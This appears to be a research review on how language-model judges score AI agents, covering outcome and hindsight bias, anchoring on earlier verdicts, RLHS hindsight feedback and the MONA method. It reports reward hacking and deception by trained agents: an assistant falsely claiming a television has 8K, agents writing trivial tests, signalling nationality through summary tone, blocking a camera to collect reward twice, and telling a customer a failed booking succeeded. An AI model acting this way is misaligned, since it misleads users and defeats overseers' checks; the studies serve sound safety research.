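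The patch in Yan and colleagues' experiment may have done no harm because it wasn't an example of the work the judge was scoring. The agents wrote tests, and the judge had no reference test to compare them with.

The harm from the reference summary appeared in two repeat runs, but only with one judge and one set of articles. The Hosho researchers had recorded a prediction of this result in advance, but in a private repository that outsiders couldn't check. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the thresholds they had set.

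The same researchers also found that a poorly informed judge's advice can make an agent's work worse. Two language models wrote responses to instructions with checkable requirements, such as a length limit, and met 84% of the requirements. The judge saw the responses but not the instructions. After revising their work on its advice, the models met only 70%, compared with 87% when they were told to revise without any advice.

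A judge's accuracy may also depend on what it is told to assess. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk, including faults that left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34 to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type, although it had no way to tell them from the correct runs. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, it flagged the faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than the correct ones. When told to check each step, it separated them perfectly. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) uses a related design, keeping the run, the judge and the criterion fixed while varying how the judge sees the evidence.

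### False news of failure

A judge that follows a true verdict will usually be right, so *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) used false verdicts to test whether judges would trust them over their own evidence. The judges were four language models that could read an agent's whole trajectory and use tools to inspect files, query databases or run code. Each judge assessed a run three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then assessed the run three more times with a note in its instructions that an expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

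In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the run. With a note that the agent had failed, the judge made the same checks and acknowledged that the migration appeared to have succeeded, but failed the run out of deference to the expert. Brown and colleagues call this over-trust. It accounted for 67 to 75% of the correct verdicts that the two Claude judges reversed.

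Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without a note, at 76.3%, but its accuracy fell to 47.0% when Brown and colleagues added false notes to the runs it had judged correctly. False notes misled Claude Sonnet 4.6 much less, lowering its accuracy from 74.7% to 66.8%.

On four of the five sets of tasks, a false report of failure did more damage than a false report of success:

| Tasks | Correct passes reversed by a false report of failure (%) | Correct fails reversed by a false report of success (%) |
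|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61 | 34 |
| File management | 50 | 18 |
| Web research | 53 | 14 |
| Terminal commands (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 28 | 5 |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 21 | 36 |

This resembles Nakayashiki's finding that chance failures mislead models more than lucky successes do. Brown and colleagues suggest that SWE-bench Verified may be an exception because its trajectories often include passing tests, which are hard to dismiss. Their experiment comes closer than Yan and colleagues' to showing that a judge told of a failure can give an agent less credit than it deserves. But the agent's work had actually succeeded, so the experiment doesn't show how a judge treats a sound decision that really failed.

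The notes sometimes helped, because a note that contradicted a mistaken verdict was correct. There were 81 corrections and 78 new errors for Sonnet, and 150 corrections and 287 new errors for Opus.

Weaker notes, in which someone admitted to having only skimmed the run and thought the agent might have failed or, in the other version, succeeded, also reversed about 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Telling Sonnet to distrust earlier reviews and reach its own conclusion cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but also cut helpful ones from 30% to 12%.

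### Scores from an earlier round

A judge can also be given an earlier verdict by accident, for example when software passes along a previous draft's score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight language models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also gave an attempt number, described the text as a revision, and included an earlier score. These scores were random and always below the pass mark of 4, but the judges weren't told this.

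Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in this condition. The drops ranged from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Scores for code reviews fell least, by 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers. Because the prompt also contained an attempt number and called the text a revision, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of including the score in the prompt.

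Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on a single summary. They had the judge reason step by step, or instructed it to ignore earlier scores and attempt numbers. The added details lowered the summary's score by 0.43 points with the standard prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.46 with the instruction. Both remedies also raised the score the summary got without the added details, so the larger drops don't imply lower final scores. With the instruction, the final score was 4.04, just above the pass mark, compared with 3.82 with the standard prompt.

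The warning worked better in a second experiment, where GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into three categories. With the standard prompt, seeing an incorrect earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the incorrect label.

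## Feedback after the consequences, and approval before them

Hiding the result from a judge is also risky, because a judge that scores advice before anyone has followed it must predict how well the advice will work, and the agent can influence that prediction. In one proposal from January 2025, evaluators therefore see the consequences before they rate an assistant. Another from the same month instead keeps later results out of the reward and relies on an overseer's forecast.

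### Ratings that reward a good impression

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an assistant on people's ratings, which they usually give straight after a conversation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that such a rating mostly measures what the customer expects to happen. Let *U*(*s*) be the benefit a customer can expect from a purchase if the facts about the product are *s*. The two kinds of rating then estimate different averages:

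immediate rating: average of *U*(*s*) over the facts that the customer believes possible

hindsight rating: average of *U*(*s*) over the facts that a separate world model considers possible

A false claim about a television raises the first average even though the television is the same. It doesn't change the second average, as long as the world model, which predicts outcomes, doesn't receive the conversation as input. This holds even if the world model makes mistakes, because the assistant's words can't affect those mistakes.

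In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see that the $1,860 and $1,438 sets have 8K and that the resolution of the $1,010 set is unspecified. An assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer bought it. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

Liang and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, if anything. The world model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the required resolution. An evaluator compares the conversation and outcome with those from a second store. Liang and colleagues train the assistant on these comparisons, using either direct preference optimization (DPO) or a reward model with proximal policy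 optimization (PPO).

### The shopping assistant

In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the evaluator and the world model. Each shop offered three versions of a product, with a price and eight features. The assistant could see every feature, although some were unspecified, and the customer had to ask about them. Liang and colleagues scored the customer's real benefit: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and, for any other purchase, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

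The results below are for Llama-2-7B as the assistant. Under "partial hindsight", the customer learned only about the product they had chosen. Both columns use a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction rating | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
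| PPO | Partial hindsight, with the assistant's own model as the world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, yet they rated the service almost perfectly. Hindsight raised the average to 0.18, which is only slightly better than buying nothing. The smaller world model simulated outcomes less accurately but still removed most of the harm.

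Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants chose questions from a menu, read replies that one of the two assistants had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service twice, before and after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

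| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row is the best evidence against immediate ratings. People rated the two assistants about equally before they knew the outcome, although one gave much worse advice. The test was narrow, with only ten scenarios and prewritten replies, but its results with real customers support the simulated results.

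Hindsight exposes a lie only if the simulated outcome reveals it. In one failure case from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. An assistant trained with partial hindsight claimed that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. Its racks were adjustable, so the customer had no reason to complain. Showing the customer the facts about all three products, which Liang and colleagues call oracle hindsight, would have revealed that the $770 model also had adjustable racks.

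The results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered real benefit, while hindsight raised the benefit. The conference version, published in July (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), covers the same three kinds of advice.

### Approval without results

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) address the opposite error, in which a good result hides bad behaviour. An agent is reward hacking when it earns a high reward in a way its developers would not want. The paper's method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), is meant to prevent hacks that take several steps, where an early action looks harmless but sets up a later payoff.

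Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows it. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast:

ordinary credit = reward for this action + all later rewards

MONA credit = reward for this action + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or a prompted language model, but must not use the action's observed consequences. This rule excludes the step labels that Math-Shepherd derives from sampled continuations. In practice, the training program treats each step of a run as a complete run. The agent can still learn a long plan if the overseer approves of each step, but it gets no credit for preparing a trick that raises its reward at a later step.

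Farquhar and colleagues built three environments, each with a tempting hack. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. For a problem about sorting lists, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Both agents trained with the same scores, and the MONA agent earned less reward but did better on tests it hadn't written.

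In the second environment, the agent summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. In the artificial data, the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. The rewarded decision earned 1 and the other earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

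Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit. The agent wrote more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones and then used the tone to decide, without mentioning nationality. MONA scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its results.

The third environment was a small grid where the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box, then push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated from the original team's released data that ordinary reinforcement learning ended up hacking 91.5% of the time. MONA never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

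These results show that MONA removes the incentive in places designed to contain one. They don't show how often such hacks would occur elsewhere.

### What poor foresight costs

In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues calculated perfect approvals from a policy that did the task properly, then added random errors. With accurate approvals, an agent that optimized only one step ahead did well. With larger errors, it often failed to finish the task unless training also counted rewards a few steps ahead. When training counted rewards too many steps ahead, the agent used the camera trick again. Even with large errors, some number of steps in between gave good performance without hacking, but a developer who can't recognize the hack would struggle to find that number.

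An accurate overseer can also limit the agent. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so MONA would have done little to reinforce it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation because an overseer may be equally unable to recognize a harmful strategy. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose hacks developers could still detect and correct.

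MONA also has a proven lower limit on performance. If the approval for each action equals the reward that a given expert could expect to earn by taking over after it, an agent that optimizes perfectly under MONA will do at least as well as the expert. A real overseer has to estimate that expected reward.

Heath also tested learned approvals. One classifier predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to lead to hacking, and the approval was the first prediction minus the second. In the best of these runs, the agent never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low figure to too little training, as the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The short training also makes the absence of hacking weak evidence that the approvals prevent it, since an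 agent that seldom finishes the task has had little chance to discover how to hack.

### A misled evaluator and a rigged result

MONA would not have stopped the shopping assistant from lying. The lie is a single step, and an overseer who believes the lie will approve it. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't solve single-step hacks and that developers need other ways to help overseers detect them.

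Hindsight can also encourage an agent to rig the result. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment by basing approval on a simulated consequence. A fixed copy of the language model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, but the agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because this led the fixed model to make the rewarded decision.

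They present this as a failure of hindsight feedback and name RLHS as an example of the approach. The comparison is fair but incomplete. The loan reward came from an answer key, while an RLHS evaluator reads the conversation as well as the outcome and, if attentive, might object to a slanted summary. But the slant was subtle, and an evaluator who sees a good result has less reason to look for it.

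The choice between the two methods therefore depends on which is easier to corrupt, the result or the evaluator's opinion. A shopping assistant can't change the resolution of a television, so feedback given in hindsight is safer. A programming agent that writes its own tests controls the result, so it is safer to have the evaluator judge the tests.

### Sound decisions that end badly

Neither method was designed mainly to be fair to unlucky agents. The shopping experiments barely test this fairness, because the assistant could see most of the facts, so a bad purchase was usually its own fault.

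Bad luck becomes possible when a feature is unspecified. Suppose the $1,010 television has a 60% chance of having 8K. Recommending the $1,438 set, which certainly has 8K, brings a benefit of 1 if the cheaper set lacks it and 1,010/1,438, or about 0.70, if the cheaper set has it too. The average benefit is 0.82. Recommending the cheaper set brings 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.20, so the careful advice is clearly better.

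But an evaluator who compares the two recommendations after one simulated outcome will prefer the gamble whenever it succeeds, which is 60% of the time. Both training methods in Liang and colleagues' main experiments learn from comparisons, which, like SWEET-RL's rankings, show which option was better but not by how much. More data would therefore teach the assistant to recommend the gamble.

Liang and colleagues prove that a rational evaluator's comparison approaches the ideal one as the simulation extends further into the future. This doesn't help the unlucky assistant, because the ideal comparison in the proof is between the same two runs and so still includes the effects of luck.

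Under MONA, nothing that happens after an early decision changes its credit. The last step can still be penalized for bad luck. In the loan environment, an agent that decides correctly given an applicant's finances still gets −1 in 30% of cases. This noise averages out over many applications.

Errors in the overseer's approval don't average out if the overseer misjudges the same kind of action every time. At the fork in the road, the agent learns to ask only if the approval for asking is above 0.8, so that asking still beats the average for going left after the deduction for asking. An overseer who foresees that an informed agent will go the correct way gives 1. But MONA doesn't prevent the overseer from knowing the correct way in advance. If that knowledge makes asking look pointless to the overseer, the agent learns to guess, as it does under the judge of first steps. Keeping later results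 out of the reward is therefore only part of information-matched judging.

### Showing many possible futures

A developer could try to keep the benefit of hindsight without rewarding luck by simulating many outcomes of the same advice. Liang and colleagues define the hindsight value in their theory as an average over possible outcomes, but their algorithm shows the evaluator only one simulated outcome for each conversation. They did not test whether showing several would work better.

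The television example suggests that a few simulations would be enough. If the evaluator compares the average benefit over two independent simulations, the gamble wins only if it succeeds in both, which happens 36% of the time. With five simulations, it wins about 8% of the time. It might be best to tell the evaluator only how often each outcome occurred. Baron and Hershey's students knew the odds and a single result still swayed them, so showing the evaluator the odds alongside one result may not be enough.

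The simulations also have to start from what the assistant could know. If the world model can look up the true resolution of the $1,010 set, a hundred simulations will all give the same answer, and a lucky guess will look like a certainty. If it has to estimate the odds, running more simulations won't correct a bad estimate. The gamble is the better advice if the chance of 8K is above about 87%, so a world model that put the chance at 90% instead of 60% would reward the wrong recommendation.

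Averaging would not stop an agent from rigging the simulation either. In the loan experiment, the slanted summaries raised the fixed model's score over many applications, so they would also have raised an average over many simulated decisions. Farquhar and colleagues rank the safety of different ways to construct approval, and they put an overseer's own predictions first. Simulations in which the overseer finishes the task rank lower. Simulations in which the agent finishes it rank lower still, because with a perfect simulator they create much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning.

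## Judging agents on the evidence they had

MONA keeps later results out of an agent's reward, but its overseer may still know facts that the agent lacked. Information-matched judging has to control everything the judge sees. While the agent works, software saves what the agent reads and does, in order. The judge then scores each step from the part of the log that comes before it:

step score = *J*(task, log before the step, the step itself)

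Once every step has a score, the developer adds the result as a separate figure.

The agent that had to find out when the architect of a small town's library died began by searching for the library. A judge that reads the log only up to that query has no reason to call it the wrong direction, because the question doesn't name the architect. When the judge scores the second query, it also sees what the first one found, just as the agent did. If the agent had repeated the first query, the judge could fairly have marked it down.

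Judging each step separately takes more computation than judging a whole run at once. A run of 50 steps needs 50 verdicts, and for each one the judge reads the log from the beginning up to that step, so it reads about 25 times as much text in total. Software that reuses the judge's processing of earlier steps can avoid much of the extra computation.

A log also can't show what the agent failed to look at. If the answer was in a file the agent could have opened but didn't, a judge that sees only the log may find a wrong answer reasonable. The judge therefore has to know what information was available to the agent as well as what it read.

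### Checking access, time and search

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) checks an agent's use of evidence with a program instead of a language model. The program compares the agent's tool calls with a contract, a file that records who may open which documents, when each was created, and where an agent has to look before claiming that something didn't happen. Software drafts the contract from the agent's run on a sample task, and a person corrects the draft. If the question is what an engineer could have known on 5 March, the program flags a document from 12 March and a record that only the sales team can open.

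The test has three kinds of question: what a named person could have known on a given date, whether something happened at all, and whether one event caused another. Each run gets a score for its answer and one for its path, meaning the evidence it gathered:

score = (answer weight × answer score + path weight × path score) × (1 − *v*)²

Here *v* is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke the rules on access and time. On questions about whether something happened, the answer has a weight of 0.3 and the path 0.7. An agent that searched everywhere it should have but answered wrongly can score up to 0.7, while one that guessed right without looking scores 0.3. A fair judge should rank them in that order. On questions about causes, both weights are 0.5, so the two agents can tie.

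Flynt tried this on a simulated company with 72 people and 22,530 events over 60 days. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 96 questions twice, once with search tools and once with only the question. On questions about whether something happened, its answers scored 0.359 with the tools and 0.487 without them. On questions about causes, they scored 0.063 with the tools and 0.220 without them. A judge that saw only the answers would have rated the agent higher when it had looked at no evidence. These are one researcher's results on artificial data, and the low scores could partly reflect a strict answer key, which requires the specific events and mechanism behind an outcome.

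The contract can also be wrong about what a person knew. One question asked whether Patty, who works in HR, could have known by 24 February about a design discussion between two colleagues. Under the contract, the answer was no, because the discussion was in a video-call transcript and HR staff can't open transcripts. The agent answered yes because Patty had attended a meeting with both colleagues in January, which is weak evidence that she knew about a different discussion. But under the contract, the answer would be no even if Patty had attended the design discussion and remembered it.

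An AI agent's knowledge is easier to track, because most of what it reads passes through its tools. But Flynt notes that the log of tool calls omits anything a developer put into the prompt beforehand, and it can't show what the agent remembers from training.

### Adding the result last

Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, keep a language-model judge but control when the result enters the evaluation. For each task, one model writes a checklist from the instructions and the official test program, without access to any runs, results or reference solution. Every item must quote the instructions word for word, which makes it harder for the checklist to include requirements from the test program that the agent wasn't given.

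A second model reads the log of a run and marks each item yes, no or abstain. Only tool outputs and file contents count as evidence, so the agent's own claim to have finished something isn't enough. The score is then

score = items marked yes / items marked yes or no

A script adds the official result only after the judge has marked every item. The result counts as one extra item, so if a run satisfies all nine items on its checklist but fails the official test, its score drops from 9/9 to 9/10. If the run passes, the script also marks every item the official test covers as yes, because the test has checked those items directly. The developer can keep the scores from before and after the official result is added.

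Qin and colleagues compared the checklist without the official result to an overall score from the same judge. The checklist separated passing runs from failing ones somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.689 against 0.619, although the interval for the paired difference just includes zero. When people compared two runs of the same task, the checklist agreed with their preference 73.0% of the time and the overall score 61.3%. Adding the official result lowered the checklist's agreement to 65.6%, which makes sense because the people hadn't seen the result.

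The option to abstain is important for fairness. Counting every abstention as a no would have widened the average gap between passing and failing runs from 0.338 to 0.445, but Qin and colleagues rejected this change because it treats missing evidence as failure. A developer who tuned the judge only to match the results would probably have made the change.

The checklist is still only partly information-matched. It measures whether the run met each requirement, not whether each decision was sensible when the agent made it. The judge also reads the whole log at once, so it can see how an early step worked out.

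*When the Critic Falls Behind* instead uses the results of runs to decide which faults deserve attention. A language model reads failed runs and writes criteria that describe recurring faults. A judge that isn't told how a run ended then marks each criterion satisfied, violated or not applicable. Afterwards, the software ranks a criterion higher if agents violate it more often in failed runs than in successful ones and if it covers many of the current failures. The top ten criteria guide changes to the agent's instructions, tools and memory.

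With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the agent, average success on unseen tasks rose from 44.2% to 53.7%, compared with 49.2% for the best rival method. These figures compare whole systems, so they don't show how much the blind judging contributed.

Ranking criteria by results can reintroduce outcome bias. Suppose vague tasks fail more often than clear ones, and a good agent asks for clarification when a task is vague. A criterion that forbids asking would then be violated mostly in failed runs and would rank high, even though asking was right. More runs wouldn't correct this, because vagueness causes both the questions and the failures. The method partly guards against this by keeping a change only if the agent does better on separate validation tasks.

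Developers can withhold the result from the judge without losing accuracy if they combine the result with the judge's score afterwards, as in the regression-test experiment by Yan and colleagues.

### Judges that see too little

A judge can also be given too little information. One of Flynt's questions was whether a wiki page involving an employee called Jamie had been created on 2 March. The agent answered that it hadn't, and named a page by somebody else as the relevant one. The page did exist, and it was one of eleven documents that the contract listed as places to look, but the agent never opened it.

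Flynt gave the question and the agent's written answer to two language models, without the log. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 even praised the agent for checking all the wiki activity on that date, which it had no way to verify. The program gave 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the path, or 0.191 overall. (The 0.000 in the paper's abstract is the answer score alone.)

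This is a single case, and the agent's answer was wrong, so a judge with the reference answer could have caught the error too. The case is good evidence that a judge needs more than a fluent answer. But Flynt didn't show the log to either judge, so we can't tell from it whether a program beats a language model that has the log.

A judge with the full log can still miss what is in it. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B judge runs by simulated customer-service agents without telling it the results, which a program had determined from the final state of the database. Of the 62 runs in the test, 52 had failed. With a generic rubric, the judge passed 9 of the failed runs.

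Quinn and colleagues then improved the rubric using known results. They repeatedly showed a language model the training runs that the judge had got wrong, together with the correct verdicts, and had it rewrite the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure. With the final rubric, the judge passed 6 of the 52 failed runs, a third fewer than with the earlier rubric, though the paper describes the reduction as about half.

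| Judge | Failed runs passed (of 52) | Successful runs failed (of 10) | Correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 9 | 8 | 72.6 |
| Generic rubric with four labelled examples | 17 | 7 | 61.3 |
| Rubric rewritten from results | 6 | 8 | 77.4 |
| Fails every run | 0 | 10 | 83.9 |

The generic and rewritten rubrics did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, in how many correct verdicts they produced. Even with the better rubric, six of the eight runs that the judge passed had failed, so a pass was weak evidence of success. On a set of shopping tasks, the rubric made almost no difference, and the judge passed 22 of 47 failed runs instead of 23.

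An information-matched judge can be right to pass a failed run, because sound work can fail. But the three customer-service runs on which the two rubrics disagreed did not fail through bad luck. In one, the booking system rejected a payment because the amounts didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. The error message was in the log, so the judge had enough information but had not been instructed to look for it. A stronger judge than this 7-billion-parameter model would probably need less instruction.

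Even a complete log sometimes doesn't contain enough evidence to tell a successful run from a failed one. Qin and colleagues applied their checklists to pairs of runs on SWE-bench Verified, where one run had fixed the bug and the other hadn't. The judge abstained on 42.1% of all the items and gave both runs the same score in 58 of the 74 pairs it could score. In one pair, both runs met every requirement in the bug report, and only the official tests showed a difference. Such a tie can be the right verdict on the agents' decisions, because both may have worked equally well with what they could see, but a developer still has to run the tests to find out whether the bug is fixed.

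### Reconstructing what a doctor knew

A software agent can leave an exact log, but a doctor doesn't, so a fair judge has to reconstruct what the doctor knew from records that other people wrote, often after the diagnosis. The choice of record matters. Zhu and colleagues found that language models diagnosed emergency patients far more accurately from benchmark-style summaries and discharge histories than from a reconstruction of the arrival record.

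The reconstruction contains the patient's sex, the triage record (main complaint, vital signs, pain and urgency) and the parts of the discharge notes that describe the patient's earlier health. Most of this barely helped the models, which were right for 25.4% of patients when given the whole reconstruction and 25.2% when given only the sex and main complaint.

To test whether style could explain the gap, Zhu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the reconstruction as a story in the style of the summaries. This raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so style explains little of the gap. The gap appeared again in a replication on 1,091 other patients, for which the researchers had fixed the rules in advance. The summaries added 11.1 points and the discharge histories added 18.1, compared with 14.2 and 19.8 in the first group.

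Deleting the names of diagnoses doesn't ensure that the judge sees only what the doctor knew, because many of the remaining clues are symptoms. One of the most informative words was "melena", the black stool that comes from bleeding in the gut. A reader can't tell from the discharge notes whether the patient mentioned it on arrival or the writer picked it out of a long list of complaints because the bleeding had by then been found. If the patient mentioned it on arrival, the doctor knew it and a fair judge should know it too.

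The gap is therefore only an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because the reconstruction leaves out most of what the patient told the emergency doctor. A judge would expect too much of the doctor if it used the discharge history, and too little if it used the reconstruction. Removing that uncertainty would require notes written at admission.

Zhu and colleagues also tested six AI agents that could order examinations before they gave a diagnosis. The agents scored 7.2 points higher on average when they started from the benchmark-style summaries, but their ranking hardly changed. An error of this kind is acceptable when choosing between agents, but not when deciding whether an agent is good enough to treat patients.

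### Choosing questions before the answers are known

Many decisions in medicine are about which question to ask or which test to order, and hindsight distorts these decisions most. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) compared choosing facts with foresight and with hindsight on 181 cases that a language model had diagnosed correctly when given all the facts. In the foresight condition, the model started from a short description and requested one fact at a time. In the hindsight condition, it read the complete case without the diagnosis and ranked the most useful facts. A fresh session then made a diagnosis from the facts each method had selected.

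| Requests or facts allowed | Correct after asking in advance (%) | Correct with facts chosen afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 55.8 |
| 3 | 33.1 | 73.5 |
| 6 | 42.0 | 75.7 |
| 12 | 52.5 | 77.3 |

Some of the gap comes from requests that produced nothing new, since three requests yielded 2.09 facts on average. But when Ling cut the hindsight list to the same number of facts, it still led to a correct diagnosis in 63.0% of cases, compared with 33.1% for the facts the model requested. Showing the model which facts were available, with the answers hidden, didn't help.

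A judge that knew the whole case could easily conclude that the model asked poor questions. In 64.6% of cases, the model made six requests without obtaining the fact that ranked first in hindsight. Ling cautions, however, that no one could use the hindsight list in practice and that some of the gap may be unavoidable.

Suppose a patient has one of ten equally likely conditions, and each has its own test. A person who has seen all the results can make the diagnosis from the one positive test. A person who has to choose tests before seeing any results will find the condition within three tries only 30% of the time, however skilled they are. Their success rate is 70 points lower even though they made no mistake.

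A judge can use the log to tell some real mistakes from bad luck. In Ling's experiment, 25.3% of the requests were for a fact that the model already had, and an information-matched judge can mark these down without knowing the diagnosis. Another 16.0% matched nothing in the record, though some of these were presumably sensible questions that the record happened not to answer. On a separate set of 200 cases, a stronger method for choosing requests raised diagnostic accuracy by 14.5 points, which suggests that agents can learn to ask better questions. It is therefore fairer to compare a question with what a good agent would have asked given the same log than with the hindsight list.

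### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Showing the judge the whole log and telling it to ignore what came later would be easier than cutting the log at every decision. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can follow such an instruction. They told three models to imagine that it was an earlier date and gave them four kinds of task: predict a share price a year ahead, give the date of an unexpected event, state facts about a topic, or list notable research papers. For prices and event dates, they counted only cases in which the model could recall the true answer when asked directly.

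An answer leaks if it uses knowledge from after the imagined date. A share price, for instance, counts as leaked if it differs from the real one by no more than 3% of the starting price. The table gives the percentage of answers that leaked, first with only the imagined date and then with an added instruction not to use later information.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
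| Share price one year ahead | 86.6 → 7.2 | 86.6 → 43.9 | 36.2 → 5.9 |
| Event one week ahead | 67.3 → 38.0 | 60.3 → 26.7 | 97.4 → 97.7 |
| Event one year ahead | 12.1 → 3.5 | 27.9 → 1.9 | 86.1 → 71.7 |
| Facts about a topic | 12.5 → 10.2 | 19.8 → 20.8 | 13.8 → 14.0 |
| Research papers | 82.0 → 86.1 | 66.2 → 80.5 | 78.4 → 77.3 |

The instruction worked well for some combinations of model and task and not at all for others, and no model was reliable on every task. It worked worst on research papers, where two of the three models leaked more with it than without it. For events, all three models leaked more when the event was a week away than when it was a year away, with or without the instruction. This is a problem for judges because an agent's result often arrives moments after its decision.

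A model can have a low leakage rate without reasoning well from the earlier date. GPT-4o's price predictions differed from human analysts' forecasts by an average of 72 dollars without the instruction and 491 dollars with it, so the model seems to have avoided the true price partly by giving absurd ones. A judge that overcorrected like this would be no fairer to the agent. Gemini's average difference rose only from 78 dollars to 85, so a model can avoid overcorrecting this much.

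Having the model check its answer for later knowledge, and rewrite it if necessary, usually worked better than the instruction. For events a week ahead, this check lowered Gemini's leakage from 97.4% to 20.0% and Claude's from 60.3% to 2.7%. For facts about a topic, it made no useful difference. The effects of Nakayashiki's note to lesson writers about sound decisions also varied across models.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about judges. The models date from 2024 and were answering questions, not grading anyone. The event questions can also leak the outcome, because asking for the exact date of a shipwreck implies that the ship sank. Most importantly, the models had learned the later facts in training, so nobody could remove them for a single question. A judge usually gets its privileged information from the prompt, and a developer can leave it out.

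That option isn't available when the judge grades old forecasts or well-known historical decisions, because its training data may include the outcomes. The developer can then use a judge whose training data ends before the outcome, or choose cases too recent to be in any available judge's training data.
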